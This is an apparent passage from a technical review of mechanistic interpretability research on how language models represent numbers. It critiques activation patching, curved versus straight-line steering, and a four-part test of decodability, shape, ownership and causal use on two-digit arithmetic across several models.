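Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how a part can outdo the whole. Suppose that two activations differ by Δ = (1, 0), and that the output rises by 1 for each unit along either coordinate, so its gradient is w = (1, 1). Replacing the whole activation changes the output by w · Δ = 1. Patching along a direction d changes it by (d · Δ)(d · w). For the direction halfway between Δ and w, which is (0.924, 0.383), this gives

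0.924 × 1.307 ≈ 1.21.

The patch has an extra effect because it moves the second coordinate by 0.924 × 0.383 ≈ 0.35, although that coordinate is the same in both activations. The direction perpendicular to d has an effect of −0.21 and would move the second coordinate back.

If the output depended only on the second coordinate, this would be the patching illusion from the first section. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* argues that patches in the residual stream, where u lies, are less prone to this illusion. But Tanyel and Ayvaz found that patching along directions trained with DAS had more effect than patching the whole activation at most residual-stream sites they tested inside networks.

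They attribute most of this excess to the usual training objective, cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a larger effect and so favours directions that exaggerate it. When they trained DAS to match a target effect instead, most of the excess disappeared. Hindupur and colleagues trained u with cross-entropy. A second training run gave almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.99 and the same IIA, but this doesn't rule out that u exaggerates the effect, because an objective that rewards the largest effect can lead every run to the same exaggerated direction.

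Another possible cause, and a less worrying one, is that the whole-activation patch covers only the number's last digit. In the example, it places the state for 99 next to an unchanged first digit 1, and this conflict may disrupt later steps. Training u towards a fixed target effect and patching both digits at once would help distinguish the two explanations.

The evidence is stronger at the second number's position. v₂ was not trained on the model's answers, and its IIA is 0.790, compared with 0.980 for the whole activation. The plane in layer 14 scores within 0.04 of the whole activation in both columns, so the remaining dimensions add little there. These results best support straight magnitude directions.

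Patching v₂ also changes the number's apparent size without transferring its digits, whereas patching the whole activation can transfer both. Hindupur and colleagues rescored the tests, requiring the complete number instead of only its first digit. The IIA of v₂ hardly changed, at 0.785, but that of the whole activation fell from 0.980 to 0.115. In one test, the whole activation for 70 replaced that for 33, and the model answered 30, with the last digit of 70.

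### Limits of the comparison study

All the causal tests on two-digit numbers use pairs that begin with different digits and are more than 10 apart. A direction that carried only the tens digit could therefore score as well as one that carried the full magnitude. The model can also distinguish 61 from 62, which are only 0.016 apart on a natural logarithmic scale, but the tests do not show whether the same directions are enough for such close pairs. The evidence for that finer claim comes from the plots of position against number. For three-digit numbers at least 100 apart, two training runs for u gave directions with a cosine of 0.82 and IIAs of 0.86 and 0.80.

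Hindupur and colleagues point out that their patches mostly establish sufficiency. Changing a direction can change the answer, but the model might still answer correctly without that direction by another route. They also warn that DAS can find shortcuts, as it did at the second number's position. The trained direction there partly encoded which number was larger instead of the number itself, so they used the principal component.

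The study covers one model and one operation on ordered values, so it is not evidence that addition uses a straight-line representation. GPT-J appears to use circular ones for addition. The evidence for the curve is also weaker than the evidence for the directions, because the plot shows the first and third principal components with a smoothed line through the averages, and smoothing alone can create an arch.

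### Ages and letters in Llama 3.1 8B

A second study suggests the opposite. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* whether a model's outputs change more naturally when its activations move along a curve than in a straight line.

Llama 3.1 8B received simple addition problems written in words. In the age task, Alice has a given age, Bob is 1 to 10 years older, and the model has to state Bob's age. This task had 909 prompts, with answers from 10 to 100. The letter task, in which the model moves one or two places through the alphabet, had 48 prompts and 24 possible answers.

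The researchers recorded activations after layer 28 of 32, at the last token of the prompt. They reduced these to 64 principal components, averaged all activations that share an answer, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They built a second curve from the model's output probabilities, averaged in the same way. To measure distances between outputs, they used the Hellinger distance,

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2,

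which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

They then measured the distance along each curve between every pair of answers and correlated the results. For comparison, they correlated straight-line distances between activations with distances along the output curve.

| Measure | Ages | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, distance along the activation curve | 0.999 | 0.999 |
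| Correlation, straight-line distance | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Steering energy, along the curve | 5.21 | 2.42 |
| Steering energy, in a straight line | 13.49 | 6.95 |

The correlation of 0.999 is weaker evidence than it looks. The distance along a curve is the sum of the steps between neighbouring values. If the steps are about equal, 20 and 50 are thirty steps apart on any curve that passes through the ages in order. Distances along two such curves therefore have a correlation near 1, even if one curve is straight and the other winds through 60 dimensions. The noisy straight line from the previous section would also give a correlation near 1.

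The low correlations for straight-line distances are more informative. In the earlier comparison with a logarithmic scale, the R² between straight-line distance and distance along the path was 0.98 for the half circle and 0.95 for the staircase. For ages, the correlation is 0.36, so R² is only 0.13. A curve close to a place code, on which straight-line distance rose evenly for the first five years and then stayed constant, would give a correlation of about 0.38. This assumes that the output curve has equal steps.

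### Steering along the curve and across it

To test cause and effect, Wurgaft and colleagues moved activations from one answer's average to another's in 50 stages and recorded the output at each stage. They averaged over 16 prompts and used up to 50 pairs of answers per task. One path followed the curve, and the other was the straight line

h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁, for t from 0 to 1.

Along the curve, the most likely answer moved through neighbouring ages or letters in order, but probability jumped between non-neighbouring values along the straight line. Near the middle of that line, an unrelated token sometimes became more likely than any age or letter.

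If the averages lay on one straight line, the two paths would coincide and the output would not jump. A place code explains the jumps. Suppose each age has its own unit, and the age's logit is proportional to that unit's activity. Halfway along the straight line from 20 to 80, the units for 20 and 80 are both at 0.5 and the unit for 50 is at 0. The output therefore switches from 20 to 80 without passing through 50.

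The steering energy in the table measures how much the outputs differ from those the model normally produces. It is the sum over the 50 stages of −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), where p is the output distribution at that stage and q is the nearest distribution on the output curve. Each term is 0 when p and q are the same. For ages, the average per stage is 0.10 when steering along the curve and 0.27 when steering along the straight line. These correspond to typical overlaps Σ√(pᵢqᵢ) of about 0.90 and 0.76.

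Another difference is that straight-line steering overwrites the entire activation, while curved steering changes only 64 principal components. This extra overwriting may account for some of the difference in energy. It is less likely to explain the jumps, because it happens at every stage of the straight path. A straight path confined to the 64 components would be a fairer comparison.

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve and, starting from a straight line, searched for activations that would produce it. They then measured how closely the activations they found followed the activation curve, using an R² based on each point's distance from the curve. The R² was 0.78 for letters, against 0.23 for the straight line, and 0.47 for ages, against 0.24. The search moved towards the curve in both tasks, but for ages about half of the variation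 in the path it found lay off the curve, so other activations can evidently produce similar outputs.

### Why neither result settles the other

A comparison has only two possible outcomes, so one number per operand is enough to decide between them. To name an age, the model has to raise the logit of one answer above those of 90 others, which is easier when the answers' representations are well separated. A comparison's output also can't jump over intermediate answers, because there are none between "first" and "second".

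The two studies also used different layers. Hindupur and colleagues patched layers 13 and 14 of 28, where Qwen still has to combine its inputs. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer, after Llama had computed the answer. Activations that late may resemble the output distributions simply because few layers separate the two. The age curve could therefore reflect how Llama prepares its answer, and an earlier layer could add the ages in some other form.

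The interventions also test different things. An interchange along v₂ changes one coordinate and tests whether the decision flips. Straight-line steering moves the activation along the difference between two averages, which need not be a magnitude direction, and checks whether the intermediate outputs look normal. A magnitude direction could exist in the age activations and have no visible effect under this steering. As Kumar and colleagues note, steering along a fitted curve shows causal use of the curve but does not compare it with other named shapes.

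To compare the results directly, a researcher would run both tasks in one model and apply both interventions at each layer. Patching the age operands along a single direction in the middle layers would be a good start. If this changed Bob's age by the right amount, the model would be using a linear representation before the curved one at layer 28.

Wurgaft and colleagues also found a high R² together with a strongly bent curve in a small network trained to predict the next frame of a simulation in which a car drives out of a valley. A linear probe on the network's image encoder recovered the car's position with an R² of about 0.95. Yet straight-line distances between activations had a correlation of only 0.06 with distances along the output curve, because the activation path nearly closes on itself, placing the two ends of the track close together.

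The researchers defined the output distributions in this case from distances between activations, so the close match between the two curves is partly built in. But the network itself generated the pictures. When the researchers moved the activation in a straight line between two positions, the pictures showed a blurred or ambiguously placed car and then jumped to the end point. When they moved it along the curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill.

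Neither a high R² nor a visible curve identifies the structure that a model uses for a given task. An analyst who knew only the probe's R² would have wrongly expected straight-line steering to work on the car, and one who saw only the curve in Qwen's number activations would have wrongly expected the comparison to depend on the curve's bends.

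## Testing decodability, shape, ownership and use on two-digit arithmetic

The studies of number comparison and of ages used different models, tasks and layers, so any of these could explain why their results differ. Kumar and colleagues asked four questions about the same activations: whether a quantity can be decoded (decodability), what shape the activations form as it changes (shape), whether that shape belongs to the quantity itself or to a related one (ownership), and whether the model's output depends on the shape (causal use).

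The models are GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia-6.9B, in which Kantamneni and Tegmark had reported the number helix. Each model added or multiplied two numbers from 0 to 99, and the researchers recorded the residual stream at five layers on the equals sign that ends the prompt. They used only problems that the model answered correctly and whose answer is a single token in all three models. All 10,000 sums are single tokens, but only 3,023 products are.

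They tested 108 quantities, including the numbers themselves, their digits, the carries and simple properties such as parity. They prepared the activations in three ways: unchanged, with the answer token's output direction removed, and rescaled to length 1. Each combination of model, task, layer, quantity and preparation is a cell, for a total of 4,860 cells, or 1,620 for each preparation.

The paper's running example is 23 × 17 = 391. Multiplying the units digits gives the units partial product, 3 × 7 = 21. This number alone determines the last digit of the answer, 1, and the carry, 2. All four tests concern that last digit.

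### A low bar for decodability

The last digit has ten centroids, one for each value from 0 to 9. Kumar and colleagues run a PCA on them, then shuffle the digits among the problems 1,000 times and repeat the PCA each time. A direction passes if the centroids vary more along it than they do in 99% of the shuffles. The leading directions that pass span the probe subspace, which has at most nine dimensions for ten digits. A quantity counts as decodable if at least one direction passes.

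With unchanged activations, 1,445 of the 1,620 cells (89%) are decodable. Of the remaining 175 cells, 155 were not tested because they had too few values with at least 30 correctly answered problems, and 20 failed the shuffle test. So nearly 99% of the tested cells passed.

A quantity can pass even if a probe would predict it badly. Take a yes-or-no property with 5,000 problems on each side and independent noise of standard deviation 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions. If the true centroids are the same, the squared distance between their estimates averages

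4,096 × (1/5,000 + 1/5,000) ≈ 1.64,

with a standard deviation of 0.036. The 99th percentile is about 0.084 above the average. A true distance of √0.084 ≈ 0.29 is therefore enough to pass about half the time, yet the best possible classifier would be right on only 56% of new problems. Kumar and colleagues do measure held-out accuracy, but only as a diagnostic that doesn't affect the verdict.

For 78% to 91% of pairs of quantities, depending on the model and task, the probe subspaces are also closer to each other than random subspaces would be. This comparison uses the smallest angle between the two subspaces, so a pair can count as close by sharing a single direction.

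Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, report similar sharing at other token positions. They had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers and probed its final layer as it wrote each digit of the answer. From a single activation, their probes recovered the correct digit, the digit the model wrote, the incoming carry and the sum of the digits in that column. Adding the carry to the column's sum gives a number whose last digit is the correct digit, so a successful probe for that digit is weak evidence that the model represents it separately.

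### Comparing shapes by evidence

To find a shape, Kumar and colleagues describe each activation by its coordinates z in the probe subspace and model them as

z = Wᵀφ(v) + noise,

where v is the value and φ(v) is a list of functions, or features, that defines the shape. The matrix W turns, stretches or flattens the shape to fit the data. Besides a cubic baseline, there are six candidates, listed below with s for the value rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The last column belongs to a calculation further down.

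| Shape | Features besides a constant | Share of a ten-unit place code |
|---|---|---|
| Line | s | 11% |
| Circle | a cosine and a sine | 22% |
| Open helix | a cosine, a sine and s | 33% |
| Concentric | a circle with a fixed drift in radius | 33% |
| Cubic baseline | s, s², s³ | 33% |
| Torus | a cosine and a sine at each of two periods | 44% |
| Ribbon | a cosine, a sine, s, and s times each wave | 56% |

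A ribbon is a helix whose radius changes steadily with the value. A torus combines two circles, so its curve winds around a doughnut-shaped surface. The candidate periods come from a Fourier analysis of the centroids. For the last digit, a period of 10 would place the digits evenly around one turn, with 9 next to 0.

The researchers score each shape by its evidence (marginal likelihood), the probability of the data averaged over all possible W, weighted by a prior. An unneeded feature lowers this average because most of its possible weights fit badly. The researchers select the best named shape if its log evidence exceeds the baseline's by at least 5 nats, or 10 nats for quantities with six or fewer values. A 5-nat difference means the data are e⁵ ≈ 150 times as probable under that shape as under the baseline.

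A small calculation shows how the penalty works. Add one feature to a shape, with noise variance, prior variance and the feature's mean square all equal to 1. If its fitted weight in one coordinate is ŵ, the log evidence from N problems changes by about

Nŵ²/2 − ln(1 + N)/2.

GPT-J answered 2,751 of the multiplication problems correctly. With that N, the penalty is 4 nats, so a net gain of 5 nats requires ŵ² ≈ 0.0065. A feature that explains less than 1% of one coordinate's variance can meet this threshold, so Kumar and colleagues describe it as necessary but not decisive. The actual gaps were much larger, with a median of 10,866 nats in the strongly supported comparisons among the paper's core quantities, such as the operands and answer digits.

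A comparison is strongly supported if the best shape also beats the runner-up by the threshold, stays ahead under nine combinations of settings, and predicts held-out problems nearly as well as any alternative. The fitted shape must also line up with the values. All 338 strongly supported comparisons selected a ribbon or a torus. Among all 1,457 cells with a fit, the ribbon had the highest evidence in 1,208, the torus in 230, the baseline in 13, the circle in 4, the open helix in 2, and the line in none. For the last digit of a product, the ribbon ranked first in GPT-J and Llama, and the torus ranked first in Pythia.

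### Why the ribbon usually wins

The two best-scoring shapes also have the most features, which makes their success harder to interpret. Suppose a place code gives each of the ten digits its own unit, so that the digits' centroids are equally far apart and have no order. The centroids then have equal variance in nine dimensions. Because W is free, any shape with m independent features accounts for m/9 of that variance, whatever the features are. The last column of the table gives this fraction for each shape. The ribbon accounts for the most, and with thousands of problems the penalty for its extra features is negligible.

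Other steps in the pipeline might reject this case. The Fourier analysis should find no dominant period, and Kumar and colleagues check their strictest verdicts against 10,000 permutations of the values. If the permutations reassign whole centroids to different digits, this check exposes a code without order, because every order fits such a code equally well. Shuffling digits among individual problems doesn't expose it, because that destroys the centroids. Another test would be to leave out entire values, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did with numbers ending in 3, and see whether the curve predicts where the missing centroids lie.

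The list of candidates also limits the result. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix has a line and four circles, but the open helix here has only one circle. If the true shape is a helix with several periods, a ribbon or torus could therefore win because it is the closest candidate available. *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex*, a study of brain wiring, shows this effect in a Bayesian comparison. When the true model was left out, nearly all the probability went to one or two of the remaining models, apparently those most like it.

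Large gaps in evidence between models don't remove this doubt. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents cases in economics and neuroscience where one model received almost all the probability although other measures of fit showed no large differences. The gaps in the arithmetic study also depend on treating the spread among problems with the same value as independent noise, but part of that spread comes systematically from other quantities. For example, 23 × 17 and 41 × 11 both end in 1, but their operands, partial products and carries differ.

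A ribbon or helix result also doesn't rule out a straight line by itself. If numbers lay on one line with an extra gap after every ten, their positions along it would have a component that repeats every ten numbers. A helix flattened onto the line can fit that component, but a cubic can't. The number of directions that passed the shuffle test is better evidence against a straight line, because the median is nine and centroids on a straight line would need only one.

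### Whose shape it is

A probe for one quantity can succeed by reading others. Suppose that a model has stored two numbers along perpendicular directions u₁ and u₂ of length 1 but has not added them:

h = a·u₁ + b·u₂.

A probe with the weight vector u₁ + u₂ returns a + b exactly, so its R² is 1. Over all pairs of numbers with the sum t, a and b both average t/2, which gives the centroids

μ(t) = (t/2)(u₁ + u₂).

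The mean activations for each sum lie on a straight line, with all their variance along the probe direction. The sum therefore passes every geometric test for a single magnitude direction, even though only the probe adds the two numbers. An intervention might not reveal the mistake either, because u₁ and u₂ encode the two numbers, so moving the activation along u₁ + u₂ changes both of them and therefore the model's answer.

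Ownership addresses this problem. Before any experiment, Kumar and colleagues listed the related quantities from which the standard written method would compute each target. For the sum, these are a and b. They project the probe subspaces of the related quantities out of every activation, then fit the shapes again and compare

Δ = g − g⊥,

where g is the evidence gap over the baseline before the removal and g⊥ is the gap after it. If the gap grows, Δ is negative and the quantity owns its shape. Otherwise the shape counts as inherited. In the example, removing u₁ and u₂ leaves nothing, so the sum's line is correctly inherited.

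For the last digit of 23 × 17, the list contains both numbers, their units digits, the partial product, the column sum and the carry. An inherited verdict is almost certain in advance. A partial product ends in 1 if the digits are 1 × 1, 3 × 7, 7 × 3 or 9 × 9. If all pairs of digits were equally common, the centroid for the digit 1 would be

¼μ(1) + ½μ(21) + ¼μ(81),

where the three terms are centroids of the partial product. Every digit's centroid is such an average, so removing the partial product's subspace removes the digit's centroids too. The digit was indeed inherited in all 30 of its cells with a verdict.

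This would happen even if the model had a circle for the last digit and stored nothing else about the partial product. The partial products 1, 21 and 81 would share one point on the circle, and removing the partial product's subspace would delete the circle. So when a quantity is a function of another on its list, "inherited" describes how the two depend on each other, but we can't tell from it which one the model represents.

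### What the ownership verdicts measure

Only 46 of the 108 quantities have a list of related quantities, and the ownership test gave a result for 1,330 cells. The quantity owns its shape in 253 of those cells (19%) and inherits it in the other 81%. The answer digits and carries own their shape in none of their 217 cells, as expected, since they depend on other quantities.

The result for carries fits Wen and colleagues' proposal that the model estimates a continuous carry potential from the columns to the right and rounds it down to get the carry. In two-digit addition, the potential for the tens column is the sum of the units digits divided by 10, and that sum is on the carry's list. If the model gets the carry by rounding the potential down, the carry doesn't need a separate shape.

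The clearest owned shape is that of the sum of the two tens digits in GPT-J's additions, at layer 20. A ribbon fits it better than the baseline by 29,580 nats. Removing the subspaces of the two tens digits removes 70% of the variance but increases the ribbon's advantage to 55,758 nats. The removed part must have either fitted the baseline better than the ribbon or partly cancelled the ribbon in the remaining part. After the removal, the centroids wind around twice with a growing radius, so the separate digits don't account for the whole shape.

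The rule is strict, however, because it counts a shape as inherited even when most of the evidence for it remains after the related quantities are removed, as when its lead falls from 10,000 nats to 6,000. The 81% may therefore include shapes that would still be selected after the removal. The rule also counts a shape as inherited if it lies entirely at right angles to the related quantities, since removing them then changes nothing and Δ is 0. This seems to be the clearest case of a shape belonging to its own quantity, but no cell had a Δ of exactly 0.

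The removal can also take out too much. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a classifier for one property can give weight to features of a correlated property, even when the first property's own features separate the classes perfectly. Removing the direction that such a classifier uses therefore damages the correlated property. The Kumar and colleagues who ran the two-digit arithmetic tests are a separate group. They use centroids instead of classifiers, but correlated quantities shift one another's centroids too, and they acknowledge that this can produce false "inherited" verdicts.

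A missing entry on a list can have the opposite effect. The larger number, the smaller number, and their signed and absolute differences own 108 of their 252 cells, the highest share of any group. Their lists contain a and b but not the sum. If both numbers are spread evenly over the range, the larger one has a correlation of √3/2 ≈ 0.87 with the sum, so a shape that belongs to the sum could appear to belong to the larger number.

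### Whether the output depends on the shape

The causal test uses the directions, at most five, that the selected shape occupies within the probe subspace. The researchers ablate the activations' components along these directions by replacing them with their averages, and patch them by replacing them with components from problems with a different value. As a control, they repeat both interventions on five random subspaces of equal dimension. A shape counts as causally active if ablating it changes the correct answer's logit by at least 0.5 more than the random ablations do on average. If the other logits stay the same, a drop of 0.5 lowers a probability of 0.90 to about 0.85.

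Across the 1,330 cells, ablating the whole probe subspace lowers accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on average, and ablating only the shape's directions lowers it by 7.7, or 61% as much. This share ranges from 32% for Llama's additions to 70% for GPT-J's. The table completes the running example, and its last row gives the average change in the correct answer's logit beyond that from random subspaces.

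| Last digit of the product | GPT-J | Llama 3.1 8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable | yes | yes | yes |
| Shape with the highest evidence | ribbon | ribbon | torus |
| Ownership | inherited | inherited | inherited |
| Effect of ablating the shape | −0.78 | −0.40 | −0.82 |

The last digit passes the causal threshold on average in two models, even though its shape is inherited in all three.

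The 61% is hard to interpret without another control. The median probe subspace has nine dimensions, and five directions are 56% of nine. Ablating five other directions from the same probe subspace would show whether the shape's directions matter more than the rest. Ablating random subspaces can't show this because they are drawn from all 4,096 dimensions. Five random directions account for an average of 5/4,096, or 0.12%, of an activation's variance, so ablating almost any five directions along which activations vary strongly would disturb the model more.

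The effects appear at plausible depths. For the core quantities in GPT-J's additions, ablating the probe subspace lowers accuracy by 2 points at layer 4 and 53 points at layer 14, and the shape's directions account for 39 of those 53 points. Most of the heads that move the two numbers to the last token are between these layers. In Llama's additions, the same ablation lowers accuracy by 0 points at layer 8 and 28 points at layer 16, shortly before the MLP that Feucht and colleagues identified as combining the inputs. At Llama's layer 28, ablating the probe subspace still lowers accuracy by 15 points, but ablating the shape's directions lowers it by only 0.2.

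Every intervention in the study acts on the equals sign, so even if the effect is small, the model may still use the same quantity at the tokens of the two numbers. The interventions also give little evidence about whether the model uses the curve itself. Setting coordinates to their average moves every digit on a circle to the same point near its centre, which destroys the information both for a model that reads an angle and for one that looks up ten separate points. Patching replaces one digit's position with another's, and it doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities either.

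An intervention based on the shape would be more specific. Feucht and colleagues steered Llama by turning its number circles to the angles of a chosen sum, at the same token. They also zeroed the two neurons that write to the period-2 circle. If that circle encodes whether the answer is odd or even, this should make the model confuse neighbouring numbers. Probability did shift from the correct answer to neighbours of the wrong parity.

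### The 46 cells that pass every test

Of the 1,330 cells with an ownership verdict, 46 (3.5%) satisfy all four claims. To count, a shape must meet the strictest standard of evidence, be owned and be causally active. The 46 cells come from only 26 combinations of model, task, layer and quantity, because a combination can pass under more than one of the three preparations. Five combinations pass under all three.

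Such a small number might suggest that the claims exclude one another, but it is close to what separate thresholds would produce. About 31.5% of the 1,330 cells meet the strictest standard for shape, 19% are owned and 42% are causally active. If these outcomes were independent, the expected number would be

1,330 × 0.315 × 0.19 × 0.42 ≈ 33.

Ownership barely predicts use in these data: 41% of owned shapes are causally active, compared with 42% of inherited ones. An analyst who kept only owned shapes would discard most of the shapes that the output depends on, including the one for the last digit of 23 × 17 in GPT-J and Pythia.
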